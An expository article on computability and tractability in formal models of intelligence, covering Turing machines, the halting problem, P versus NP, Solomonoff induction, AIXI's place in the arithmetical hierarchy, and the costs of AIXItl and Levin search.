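# Computability and tractability in formal models of intelligence

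## What it means to compute a function, and what it means to compute it in feasible time

A formal model of intelligence describes mathematically how a predictor or decision-maker uses what it has observed. The description is a function, a rule that pairs every possible input with exactly one output. Here the input is a history (everything an agent has seen and done so far), and the output is a probability for the next observation or a choice of the next action. Researchers in artificial intelligence, cognitive science and philosophy use such functions to state what ideal reasoning would be or to describe how people actually reason.

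Some of the best-known of these functions are uncomputable, meaning that no machine could compute them, however long it ran. Others are computable, but a machine would have to run for longer than the universe has existed. Nobody gets the answer in either case, but the two failures fall under separate theories. Computability theory, which dates from the 1930s, deals with what step-by-step procedures can do at all. Complexity theory grew out of it in the 1960s and deals with what they can do in limited time and memory.

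### Specification and procedure

A function specifies which output goes with each input, but not how to compute that output. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The top level, which he called the computational theory, covers what the register computes and why. It computes addition because of how we expect a bill to behave: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. The middle level covers how the register represents numbers and what steps it performs on them, such as adding the rightmost decimal digits first and carrying when a sum exceeds nine. A register that worked in binary would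 follow different steps and reach the same totals. The bottom level is the hardware, and a child with a pencil may follow the same steps as the register's transistors.

The top two of Marr's levels are the specification, which defines the function a system should compute, and the procedure (or algorithm), which gives the steps for computing it. Marr thought that confusing the two led people to make bad objections. For example, Noam Chomsky's transformational grammar is a theory of which syntactic structure belongs to each English sentence. The computer scientist Terry Winograd had criticised it because, he said, nobody could make it run on a computer. Marr answered that Chomsky had offered a specification, and that finding an algorithm for it was a separate job that somebody also had to do.

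That is a good answer provided there is an algorithm to find. For some perfectly precise specifications there is none.

### Functions that some program computes

Proving that no procedure exists for a task requires a definition of "procedure" that covers all of them. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, based his on a "computer", which then meant a person who did calculations, working on squared paper. This person can see only a limited number of squares at once, uses finitely many symbols, and is always in one of finitely many "states of mind". Turing argued that if there were infinitely many states, some would be so similar that the person would confuse them.

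The machine he described keeps only these features. It has a tape divided into squares and a finite list of internal configurations. At each step it scans one square. The symbol on that square and the current configuration determine what the machine writes or erases, if anything, whether it moves one square left or right, and which configuration it enters next. Turing's first example has four configurations and prints 0 1 0 1 without end. It prints a 0 and moves right in the first configuration, moves right in the second, prints a 1 and moves right in the third, and moves right in the fourth before returning to the first. Turing also showed that one can write any such machine's table of rules as a string of symbols, and that a single universal machine with that string on its tape will reproduce the behaviour of the machine described, so programs can serve as input to other programs.

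A function is computable if some Turing machine, started on any input, stops with the right output after a finite number of steps, however large. Nobody can prove that this definition captures every procedure, because the everyday notion of a procedure is not a mathematical object, and Turing admitted that all arguments for the claim ultimately appeal to intuition. There is still good evidence for it. Alonzo Church had reached a definition by a quite different route, as had Kurt Gödel and Stephen Kleene, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* recounts that all of these definitions pick out the same class of functions, as do many proposed since.

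The standard example of a function that is not computable is the halting problem, which is to determine, given a program and an input, whether the program ever stops when run on that input. Suppose some program H always determined this correctly. We could then write a program q that takes any program p as input, uses H to determine whether p would stop if given its own text, and then loops forever if p would stop and stops if p would not. When q is run on its own text, it therefore stops exactly when it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

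*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) presents the argument in this form, which does not depend on any feature specific to Turing machines. Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, stated a version for the programming language Lisp and checked it with a proof-checking program. A faster machine or more memory would make no difference, because the proof does not refer to speed or memory.

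Textbooks usually credit Turing with proving the halting problem undecidable, which is a little generous. Hamkins and Nenu found that the word "halt" does not occur in his 1936 paper, and that Turing meant his machines to run forever. He proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will print digits forever, and that none can determine whether it will ever print a given symbol. The second task is equivalent to the halting problem. The familiar self-referential argument appears in a 1952 textbook by Kleene, and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 textbook by Martin Davis. Hamkins and Nenu still consider it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since nearly all the ideas are his.

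The theorem rules out only a single program that can tell, for every program, whether it stops. For many programs the answer is obvious, whether they stop or not. If a program stops, one can find this out by running it and waiting, but if it does not, there is never a point at which one can safely give up. For example, suppose a program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. It stops exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. H would therefore have settled that conjecture, along with every other claim that a single checkable counterexample would refute, which makes it less surprising that H does not exist.

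### Functions that some program computes in feasible time

Suppose a program always stops with the right answer. Complexity theorists measure its running time as a function of the size of the input, meaning the input's length as written down. For each size, they count the steps the program takes on the worst input of that size. The running time on a single input would not be a useful measure, since any program is quick on a small enough input.

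A function isn't necessarily hard to compute just because one procedure for computing it is slow. For example, one way to decide whether two whole numbers share a factor greater than 1 is to try every candidate divisor in turn, which for numbers of 400 digits could take something like 10⁴⁰⁰ divisions. Euclid's algorithm instead repeatedly replaces the larger number with the remainder after dividing it by the smaller. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the number of remainders it needs is never more than about five times the number of digits, so about 2,000 divisions are enough.

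A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³ (up to a constant factor). It runs in exponential time if the steps grow like 2ⁿ. How far these come apart is plain from figures that van Rooij, Blokpoel and colleagues, in *Cognition and Intractability*, worked out for an imaginary brain that performs 100 steps a second:

| Input size n | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps |
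|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 4 seconds | 2.9 hours |
| 30 | 9 seconds | 4.1 months |
| 40 | 16 seconds | 3.5 centuries |
| 100 | 1.7 minutes | 4 × 10¹⁸ centuries |

A faster brain hardly helps. Since 2¹⁰ is about a thousand, a machine a thousand times as fast gets through inputs only ten items longer in the same time. This is the reason for drawing the line where theorists usually draw it: a function is tractable if some program computes it in polynomial time, and intractable if it is computable but no program does. P is the name for the class of yes-or-no problems on the tractable side. (One can quarrel with the line, which counts n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps as feasible.)

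For many problems of practical interest nobody knows on which side they fall. The central example is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. The input is a formula built from variables that can be true or false, joined by "and", "or" and "not", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true. Take

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C).

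Setting A and C to true and B to false works, so the answer is yes. With three variables there are only eight assignments to try. With n variables there are 2ⁿ, and every known method takes exponential time on the worst formulas.

Checking a proposed assignment, however, is quick, since it only requires substituting the values and reading off the result. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, which may take days to put together but can be checked at a glance once it is done. The class NP consists of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "not polynomial", after an imaginary machine that could guess the evidence and then check it. Every problem in P is also in NP.

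Stephen Cook showed in 1971, and Leonid Levin independently in 1973, that any problem in NP can be translated into SAT in polynomial time. The translation uses a formula to describe a run of a program that checks solutions to the problem. The formula's variables record what is on each square of the program's tape at each step. Its clauses require that the computation start from the given input, that each step follow from the one before, and that the program end by accepting. An assignment satisfies the formula exactly if it encodes a successful check, so the formula is satisfiable exactly if the answer to the original problem is yes. Because the check takes only polynomially many steps, the formula can be written out in polynomial time.

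A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in this way. A polynomial-time program for one NP-hard problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, and P and NP would be the same class. Nearly all theorists believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, still treated the question as open in June 2026 but raised the possibility that an AI-generated proof might be near. The question is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars, and CNN (2026) reported in September that only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture, had an officially accepted solution. Calling an NP-hard function intractable therefore means that it is intractable if P differs from NP.

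Van Rooij and colleagues illustrate this with a model of human choice in which a person ordering a pizza picks the combination of toppings with the highest value for them. This specification doesn't restrict how the values of different combinations are related, so the only sure way to find the best one is to check them all, and with 30 toppings there are over a billion. If the value of a pizza is instead the sum of the values of its toppings, the person can go through the list once and take every topping with a positive value. This is fast, but it is a poor model of anyone who likes olives and likes pineapple but dislikes the two together. Adding a bonus or a penalty for each pair of toppings makes the model more believable, but it also makes the problem NP-hard. All three specifications describe a person who maximises value, but whether the maximising is feasible depends on how the values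 of toppings combine, a detail that a theorist could easily settle without thinking about it.

### One problem of each kind

Sorting a list is both computable and tractable. Standard methods can alphabetize a million names with roughly twenty million comparisons. Satisfiability is computable, since an algorithm can try every assignment, but it is intractable for large formulas if P differs from NP. At a billion assignments a second, trying every assignment to 100 variables would take about forty trillion years. The halting problem is uncomputable, so no algorithm can solve it for every input, however long it runs.

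Every tractable function is computable, because a program that runs in polynomial time always finishes. But some computable functions are not tractable, and we can prove this without settling P versus NP by adding a time limit to the halting argument. Let d be a program that takes any program p, of length n, as input and runs p on p's own text for up to 2ⁿ steps. If p answers yes or no in that time, d gives the opposite answer; otherwise, d answers no. Since d always stops, the function it computes is computable. Suppose some polynomial-time program computed the same function. Because 2ⁿ eventually exceeds every polynomial, we could pad that program with idle instructions until its length n was large enough for it to finish on its own text within 2ⁿ steps. Given the padded text, d would return the opposite of the program's answer, so the two could not compute the same function. Juris Hartmanis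 and Richard Stearns proved a general theorem of this kind in 1965.

The program d exists only for the sake of the proof, but there are natural examples too. *Introduction to Complexity Theory* (Bruda, 2024), a set of university lecture notes, lists deciding which statements of Presburger arithmetic are true as a provably intractable problem. Presburger arithmetic is the theory of the whole numbers with addition but without multiplication. The notes use a separate category, "neither here nor there", for problems for which nobody has either found a polynomial-time program or proved that none exists. Strictly speaking, SAT belongs in that category.

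All these labels apply to functions, and so to specifications. A function is uncomputable if no possible procedure computes it, and intractable if no fast one does. This limits Marr's defence of Chomsky. A theorist who has specified a function may fairly leave the algorithm to somebody else, but not if there is provably no algorithm, and it is at least awkward if the only algorithms would take far too long to run.

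Theorists of intelligence have often knowingly proposed functions that no procedure computes, or that none computes in feasible time. Solomonoff induction, a rule for prediction that takes into account every program that might have produced the data, is uncomputable. So is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an agent that uses such a rule to choose its actions. Many models of planning and belief are computable but NP-hard. A brain or a robot has to work by some procedure and finish in time to act, so why would anyone model a mind by such a function?

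## Models of prediction and action that no computer can run

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a method of prediction that works on any data with a computable pattern, without requiring anyone to specify the kind of pattern in advance. In 2000 Hutter extended it to an agent that acts. Both models are attractive because they are so general, but their generality also makes them uncomputable.

### Solomonoff's prior

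Suppose data arrive one bit at a time, and after each bit a predictor gives a probability that the next will be a 1. Solomonoff's method starts by assigning every finite bit string x a number M(x), the probability that a random program would print x.

To make "random program" precise, take a universal machine that reads its program one bit at a time and prints its output one bit at a time, never erasing anything. Whenever it needs another bit of program, toss a fair coin. Most of the resulting programs print rubbish or get stuck, but some print x before anything else. Let p be one of these, cut off at the last bit that the machine reads before it finishes x, and write |p| for its length. The coin spells out p with probability 2^(−|p|), because each of |p| tosses has to come out right. Adding up these probabilities gives

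M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

A program that is one bit longer counts half as much. Consider a string of a thousand zeros. A coin that had to produce the string directly would manage it with probability 2^(−1000). But if some 12-bit program prints zeros forever, M gives the string a probability of at least 2^(−12), or about 1 in 4,000, and it gives a million zeros at least that much too. (The exact numbers depend on which universal machine one picks.)

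The predicted probability of a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. This is ordinary Bayesian updating. Every program whose output has disagreed with the data drops out, and the rest keep their relative weights. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x), which makes M a semimeasure rather than a probability measure. Rescaling the predictions removes the shortfall, but the programs that stop printing are useful.

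M learns fast. Suppose a k-bit program generates the data. That program alone contributes at least 2^(−k) to the probability M(x) of any initial segment x of the sequence. M(x) is at most the product of the probabilities that M assigned to the successive bits of x, so this product never falls below 2^(−k). Each time M assigns the actual next bit a probability of ½ or less, the product at least halves. This can therefore happen at most k times in the whole infinite sequence, and the probabilities of the actual bits must approach 1.

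Similar reasoning applies to random processes, such as a biased coin, if some program computes their probabilities. For any such process μ, there is a constant w greater than zero such that M(x) is at least w times μ(x) for every string x. Most of the theory depends on this property, called dominance. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) gives the resulting theorem, which Solomonoff proved in 1978. It concerns the squared difference between M's probability for the next bit and the true probability. The expected total of this squared difference over infinitely many steps is finite and is at most a constant times K(μ), the length of the shortest program that computes μ. The difference therefore converges to zero with probability 1.

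### AIXI

Hutter's agent AIXI has to choose actions as well as predict. At each time step t it takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. The history h records all the actions and percepts so far. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probabilities of percepts when it receives the agent's actions, and AIXI's counterpart of M is a weighted sum of all the environments in a very large class:

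ξ(percepts, given actions) = the sum over ν of w(ν) · ν(percepts, given actions).

The weight w(ν) is proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), so simpler environments again count for more. AIXI takes whichever action a has the highest value Q(h, a), where

Q(h, a) = the sum over percepts e of ξ(e | h, a) · [γ(t) · r + V(h, a, e)].

Here ξ(e | h, a) is the probability of receiving e after history h and action a. The reward in e is r, and the discount γ(t) sets how much a reward at time t counts. The discounts have a finite sum, so an infinite future has a finite value. V(h, a, e) is the value of the future after a and e are added to the history, if the agent acts optimally from then on. V of any history is therefore the highest Q of any action at that history.

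This definition is circular because Q and V depend on each other. One can still obtain values from it by setting V to zero after some distant step m, working backwards from m to the present, and then letting m grow without limit. Written out in full, the formula repeatedly alternates between taking the best action and averaging over the percepts that might follow.

The alternation gives AIXI a reason to experiment. Suppose two steps remain, without discounting. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.6. Lever B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the two possibilities have equal weight. For a single pull, A is better, because B averages 0.5. Over two pulls, choosing A twice gives 1.2. If the agent starts with B, half the time it gets 1, stays with B and totals 2. The other half it gets 0, switches to A and totals 0.6. The average is 1.3, so AIXI pulls B first, even though its formula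 has no separate term that rewards exploration.

AIXI does not always experiment enough. Leike and Hutter note that it learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but not necessarily those of actions it never tries. It can keep avoiding a good action that its prior makes look bad, and so may never come close to the best possible behaviour. Many researchers still treat AIXI as a theoretical limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report which Hutter co-wrote, places such "universal AI" at the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

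### Why a universal predictor cannot be computable

M is uncomputable because of what it achieves, and any other predictor that achieved as much would be uncomputable too. The infinite sum in M's definition does not by itself make M uncomputable, since programs can compute many infinite sums to any desired accuracy, including several that give the digits of π.

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no computable predictor can eventually learn every computable sequence. He was objecting to Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, presents the argument as a conflict between two conditions on a universal predictor: it should eventually learn all such sequences, and it should be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it.

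The argument is easiest to follow on a particular predictor. Laplace's rule, which dates from the eighteenth century, sets the probability that the next bit is a 1 at

(number of ones so far + 1) / (n + 2)

after n bits. It is a sensible rule for a coin of unknown bias. After 70 ones in 100 tosses it gives 71/102, or about 0.70. Now let an adversary choose the bits. The adversary works out what the rule predicts and outputs the bit to which the rule gave a probability of at most ½, choosing 0 in a tie.

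| Bits so far | Laplace's probability of a 1 | Adversary's next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 |

The result is 010101…, an obvious pattern that Laplace's rule never learns. After 1,001 bits, the next bit is certain to be a 1, but the rule gives it a probability of 501/1003, still slightly under a half.

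Laplace's rule can be patched to learn the alternating sequence at once, but the patched rule fails on a different sequence, 10 followed by 010101…. The patched rule gives half the initial weight to Laplace's rule and half to the hypothesis that the sequence is exactly 010101…, and updates in the Bayesian way. Its first prediction gives a 1 only a quarter of the probability, so the adversary outputs 1. That refutes the new hypothesis and leaves all the weight on Laplace's rule, and the adversary then produces 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on.

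No further patch can make a computable predictor learn every computable sequence. Every computable predictor has a computable adversary, which runs the predictor and outputs the less likely bit. (If the probabilities are real numbers that the adversary can only estimate, it can output a bit with a probability below 0.51, say.) The adversary's sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor does not learn it. M learns every computable sequence, so no program can compute its predictions. M also has an adversary, but no program generates that adversary's sequence, so M need not learn it.

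Leaving out the programs that get stuck doesn't help. A Bayesian mixture of all the programs that print forever would be universal, but computing it would require a list of exactly those programs, and no program can produce such a list. If a program could, another program could print the opposite of the first bit of the first listed program's output, then the opposite of the second bit of the second's, and so on. This new program would print forever, but its output would differ from that of every program on the list.

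Leike and Hutter prove in a similar way that AIXI is uncomputable. Suppose some program computed AIXI's choices. Then another program could simulate AIXI and serve as an environment μ that gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and the full reward of 1 at every step once the agent has deviated. In this environment, AIXI follows its own policy and receives nothing, so the reward it expects from continuing eventually falls below any positive number. But μ is computable, so AIXI gives it some positive initial weight w, and that weight never falls because μ's predictions are always right. Deviating therefore has an expected value of at least w, on a scale where full reward forever has value 1. Once the expected value of continuing is below w, deviating is the better action. AIXI by definition takes the best action, so it would deviate from its own policy, which is impossible.

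### How complex a powerful predictor has to be

Putnam's argument still allows a computable predictor to learn a great many sequences. But Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no short computable predictor learns every reasonably simple sequence. He measured the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that prints it, and measured the complexity of a predictor in the same way. He counted a sequence as learned if the predictor's guesses were all correct from some point on.

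The proof builds an adversary from the predictor plus a few lines of code that reverse its guesses. The predictor fails on the sequence this adversary generates, which is hardly more complex than the predictor. For example, a predictor 10,000 bits long fails on some sequence with a complexity of not much more than 10,000 bits. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n.

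Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that is all zeros after some point, however complex its beginning, but it will learn few other very complex sequences.

Legg also showed that a predictor with complexity slightly more than n can learn to predict every infinite sequence generated by a program of length up to n. There are finitely many such programs, and some number h of them print forever. The predictor stores h. At each step it runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have printed one bit more than it has seen, then predicts the next bit using one whose output matches the data so far. Eventually only the programs that print forever print enough bits, and the predictor settles on a correct one. The extra complexity comes from storing h, which no general procedure can compute for every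 n.

Legg's last theorem shows that for large n, a given system of axioms can't prove that any particular program learns to predict every sequence up to complexity n, even though such programs exist. Suppose a search program looked through the system's proofs for one that some particular predictor learns all these sequences. The search program would need to contain little more than the axioms and the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down. If it found a proof, it would output the predictor, which would therefore have a short description. But any such predictor must have a complexity of about n, so for large n there is no proof to find. Legg estimated that this limit sets in at around 1,000 bits.

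Legg concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly a matter of experiment. A less discouraging result in the same paper is that a single short predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps (for all n after some point). After seeing n bits, it runs every program of length up to n for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts the next bit from the first program in alphabetical order that matches the data. The sequences that need a complex predictor are therefore ones that take exponential time to generate, and nobody is likely to meet many bits of one. But the short predictor is very slow, and after 50 bits it already needs about 5 × 10³⁰ steps to make its next guess.

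### Degrees of uncomputability

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others, and the halting problem is one of the easier ones. A computer can guess whether a program stops by running it, answering "no" at first and switching to "yes" if the program stops. For every program, the answer changes at most once and is eventually correct, but this method never confirms that a "no" is final.

A function is limit computable if some program produces a series of guesses that settles on the right answer, or converges to it if the answer is a real number. It is lower semicomputable if the guesses also never decrease, so each is a lower bound.

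The arithmetical hierarchy extends this into a ranking of yes-or-no questions by the alternating quantifiers needed to state them. "There is a step at which the program stops" has one quantifier, "there is", and belongs to the level Σ₁. Its negation, "at every step the program is still running", belongs to Π₁. "For every input, there is a step at which the program stops" has two quantifiers, starting with "for every", and belongs to Π₂. Questions of the form "there is … for every …" belong to Σ₂. A question that belongs to both Σₙ and Πₙ also belongs to Δₙ. The Δ₁ questions are exactly the computable ones, and the Δ₂ questions are exactly the limit-computable ones. A real-valued function f has the same level as the question of whether f(x) is greater than a given rational number q.

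Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, placed M and its relatives in this hierarchy. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, did the same for AIXI, and their 2017 paper combines the two. These are their main results, where ε is any fixed loss, however small:

| Function | Level | In words |
|---|---|---|
| M(x) | Σ₁, not Δ₁ | Lower semicomputable, not computable |
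| M's probability for the next bit | Δ₂, neither Σ₁ nor Π₁ | Limit computable, but not from below or above |
| M without the programs that get stuck | Π₂, not Δ₂ * | Not limit computable |
| AIXI | Δ₃ at most, Σ₁-hard * | Uncomputable |
| AIXI to within ε | Δ₂ at most, Σ₁-hard * | Limit computable, not computable |
| Best policy in a known, computable environment | Δ₂ at most | Limit computable |
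| The same to within ε | Δ₁ | Computable |

\* The lower bound holds for particular universal machines. "Σ₁-hard" means at least as hard as the halting problem.

M(x) is lower semicomputable because one can run all programs in parallel, a few steps of each at a time, and add 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever a program p finishes printing x. The total never falls, and it converges to M(x). If M(x) exceeds a number q, the total eventually passes q, which confirms that M(x) > q. Otherwise the total stays at or below q forever, and one can never rule out that another program will add to it.

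This procedure works only because M includes the programs that get stuck. To leave them out, one would have to know which programs print forever, a question Turing proved undecidable in 1936. That question has the form "for every length, there is a step by which the program has printed that much", which explains the Π₂ in the table. Levin made the theory rigorous around 1970 by working with semimeasures throughout. According to Sterkenburg, the point of this move is that it seems to escape Putnam's argument. M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure and is one itself.

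The escape fails for prediction. A prediction is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), and although the estimates of both numbers only rise, the estimate of their ratio can rise and fall. Sterkenburg uses a second adversary to prove that no other method can approximate the predictions from below either. If such a method existed, the adversary could output 1s until the method confirmed that M gives another 1 a probability above ½. This confirmation must come, because an endless run of 1s is computable and M learns it. The adversary would then output a 0 and repeat the process forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet M would be wrong about it infinitely often, which contradicts the guarantee that M learns computable sequences. The adversary depends on being able to confirm in a finite time that a probability exceeds ½. Guesses that merely converge do not provide this confirmation, and M's predictions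 are only limit computable.

Sterkenburg points out that Putnam's original argument also shows that no limit-computable predictor does as well as every other limit-computable predictor, once the ordinary machine in the argument is replaced by one that can consult the answers to the halting problem. The argument applies again at every higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

### Ties between actions

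AIXI has a further difficulty because it must pick the action with exactly the highest value. Suppose actions A and B are each worth exactly 1/2, and a program can only estimate their values. Its estimates for A are 1/2 − 1, 1/2 + 1/2, 1/2 − 1/3, 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, while its estimate for B is always 1/2. Both sequences of estimates converge to the right value, but the action with the higher estimate changes at every stage, so the program never settles on one, even though either would be fine. It can't detect the tie either, because two values that agree to a thousand decimal places may still differ in the next.

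Leike and Hutter turn this into a proof with an environment in which finding the best action answers a Π₂ question. A simplified version uses the question of whether a program stops on every input. Action B always gives the full reward. After action A, the environment picks an input at random, with a nonzero chance for every input, and gives the full reward only if the program stops on it. The two actions are equally good if the program stops on every input, and B is better if it fails to stop on even one. An optimal agent that prefers A in a tie will therefore choose A exactly when the program always stops, and no computable series of guesses can settle every question of that kind.

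If the agent can accept a small loss, then in the first example it could keep its current choice unless the other action's estimate was more than 0.01 higher. After the hundredth stage it would never switch again, and its action would be within 0.01 of the best. (Leike and Hutter's proof rounds the values to a grid, which serves the same purpose.) In the second example, the agent would only need to know about enough inputs to account for nearly all of the probability. This is why an ε-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable.

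The last two rows of the table isolate the effect of ties. If the agent knows its environment and a program can compute the environment's probabilities and the discounts, a program can also find a policy within ε of the best by ignoring everything beyond the point where the total remaining discounted reward is too small to matter. Requiring the exact best policy raises the level from Δ₁ to Δ₂, and for AIXI the same requirement raises the upper bound from Δ₂ to Δ₃. Ties do not account for all of AIXI's difficulty, because Leike and Hutter show that, for one universal machine, even an agent within 1/9 of the optimum would have to solve the halting problem.

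They conclude that AIXI is not limit computable, but the bounds in their tables are weaker than this conclusion. The environment that poses Π₂ questions is a particular one, whereas AIXI maximises reward in the mixture ξ. For AIXI as defined by the formula for Q, they prove only that it is no higher than Δ₃ and that, for some machines, it is at least as hard as the halting problem. The halting problem is limit computable, so this lower bound does not rule out limit computability for AIXI. They do prove a bound that rules it out under Hutter's original definition of value, again for particular machines.

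The original definition counted rewards only from histories that continue forever, which leads to strange choices. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment stops producing percepts, and another gives a reward of 0.001, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under the original definition, the agent chooses the second action. The formula for Q counts rewards as they arrive, so the agent chooses the first. With an infinite future, the original definition also makes even an approximately optimal AIXI Π₂-hard for some machines, so Leike and Hutter had to change the definition to get a limit-computable version.

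Their proof also requires that rewards are never negative, so that the estimated value can only rise as the agent looks further ahead. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a general utility function and finds that an agent's value may then no longer be lower semicomputable. Because ξ is lower semicomputable and AIXI is not, AIXI's guarantees need not hold in a world that contains other AIXIs, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes.

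### Approximations that never announce their accuracy

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because no ordinary program can even approximate one that is not. A limit-computable function has an anytime algorithm, which gives a current answer whenever it is stopped. If the algorithm has run for long enough, that answer is close to the right one.

No program can calculate how long the approximation of M must run to reach a given accuracy. For π, a program can work out in advance how many steps will give a thousand correct digits. If a program could do the same for M's predictions, taking the data and a margin of error and returning a sufficient running time, one could run the approximation for that long and stop. The predictions would then be computable, which Putnam's argument rules out. The time needed therefore grows faster than any computable estimate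 of it.

However, a predictor that has to answer before the next bit arrives must stop approximating at some point. Sterkenburg poses this as a dilemma. If the stopping rule is computable, such as "run for a million steps" or "run for 2ⁿ steps after n bits", then the approximation and the rule together form a computable predictor. As with any computable predictor, an adversary can construct a computable sequence that it never learns. If the rule is not computable, nobody can follow it, and it is unclear in what sense the ideal was ever attainable. Every version of Solomonoff induction or AIXI that a computer can run, including Hutter's time-limited variant AIXItl, uses a computable stopping rule and therefore gives up universality.

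## Models that can be computed but not in feasible time

Adding a computable stopping rule to AIXI makes it computable, but not fast. AIXItl, Hutter's time-limited version, always finishes its calculation, but even with very modest settings it would take tens of thousands of years to choose one action. Universality is only part of the reason, since planning and Bayesian inference can be intractable even for an agent that already knows exactly how its small environment works.

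### AIXItl

AIXItl considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per cycle, where a cycle is one action and the percept that follows. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* presented the construction in 2000, and his *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains it step by step.

AIXItl searches among programs that choose actions, whatever method they use. Hutter rejected the more obvious approach of keeping AIXI's formula and dropping every environment that exceeds the limits, because the agent would still have to search through every sequence of actions and percepts up to its horizon. In chess, that agent would beat any program that examines every line of play in time t, but such programs play badly.

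In each cycle, every candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect from then on. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. A worthless program could win every time by printing an enormous number, so AIXItl admits only programs with a proof that their estimates are never too high. The standard is the reward to expect under AIXI's mixture ξ if the program stays in control. The steps are:

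1. Before the first cycle, go through all strings of some fixed length P and pick out those that prove, for some program, that it never overrates itself. Keep these programs.
2. Discard any program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the history for up to t steps. If a program doesn't finish, set its estimate to 0.
4. Take the action with the highest estimate, receive the next percept and return to step 3.

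The expected reward is uncomputable, but its optimal value is lower semicomputable, so a program can approximate that value from below. For example, it can run the approximation for a million steps and report the total so far, which is provably no higher than the optimal value. As the step limit grows, these estimates can get arbitrarily close to the optimal value.

Step 3 runs up to 2^l programs for t steps each, so a cycle takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. If l = 100 and t = 1, this is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, or 40,000 years at 10¹⁸ steps a second. No useful program finishes in one step, and 100 bits is only about twelve characters of text. Each additional bit doubles the time, so at 119 bits a single action would take longer than the universe has existed.

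Better computers would help very little. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts improved algorithms as well as more and faster chips, grows about tenfold a year. A tenfold increase allows l to rise by 3.3 bits. At that rate, l would take about 2,400 years to rise from 100 bits to 8,000, the length of a thousand-character program.

The search for proofs in step 1 takes even more computation, on the order of P² · 2^P steps. A proof about a program has to include the program, so P must be larger than l, and Hutter expects it to be much larger.

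In return, AIXItl's chosen action always comes with an estimate at least as high as that of any program that meets the limits and has a proof of length P or less. But the guarantee covers only estimates, so a program that acts well but cannot justify a high estimate will lose to one that can. The winning program may also change from one cycle to the next, so one program may have to continue a plan that another started. Hutter compares this to taking over somebody else's chess game halfway through. He still considered it real progress to have reduced artificial intelligence to "(mere) computational questions". Most of the difficulty lies in those questions, because the computation time still includes a factor of 2^l.

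### Charging programs for their running time

AIXI's prior depends on the length of programs but not on how long they run. Hutter gives the example of an agent that receives a public key and an encrypted message. A short program can decrypt the message by finding the prime factors of the key and then applying a standard formula. AIXI would need few observations to learn this rule, but no known method lets an ordinary computer factor a large key in reasonable time.

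*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) distinguishes an output's complexity, the length of its shortest program, from its computational depth, the least work needed to produce it with a program close to the shortest. An output can have low complexity and great depth, and producing it with less work may then require a much longer program. For instance, a chess program that stores a table of endgame results is longer than one that calculates them, but it does less computation during play.

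In 1973, in the same paper as his work on NP-completeness, Leonid Levin described a search method that takes both program length and running time into account. The method, now known as Levin search, applies to problems whose solutions are quick to check. In round k, it runs every program p of length |p| up to k for 2^(k−|p|) steps and checks its output. In round 20, for example, a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 15-bit program gets 32. If no program is the beginning of another, round k takes at most 2^k steps in total. If some program p finds and checks a solution in t steps, Levin search finds one in at most about 4 · 2^|p| · t steps, without anyone having to know p.

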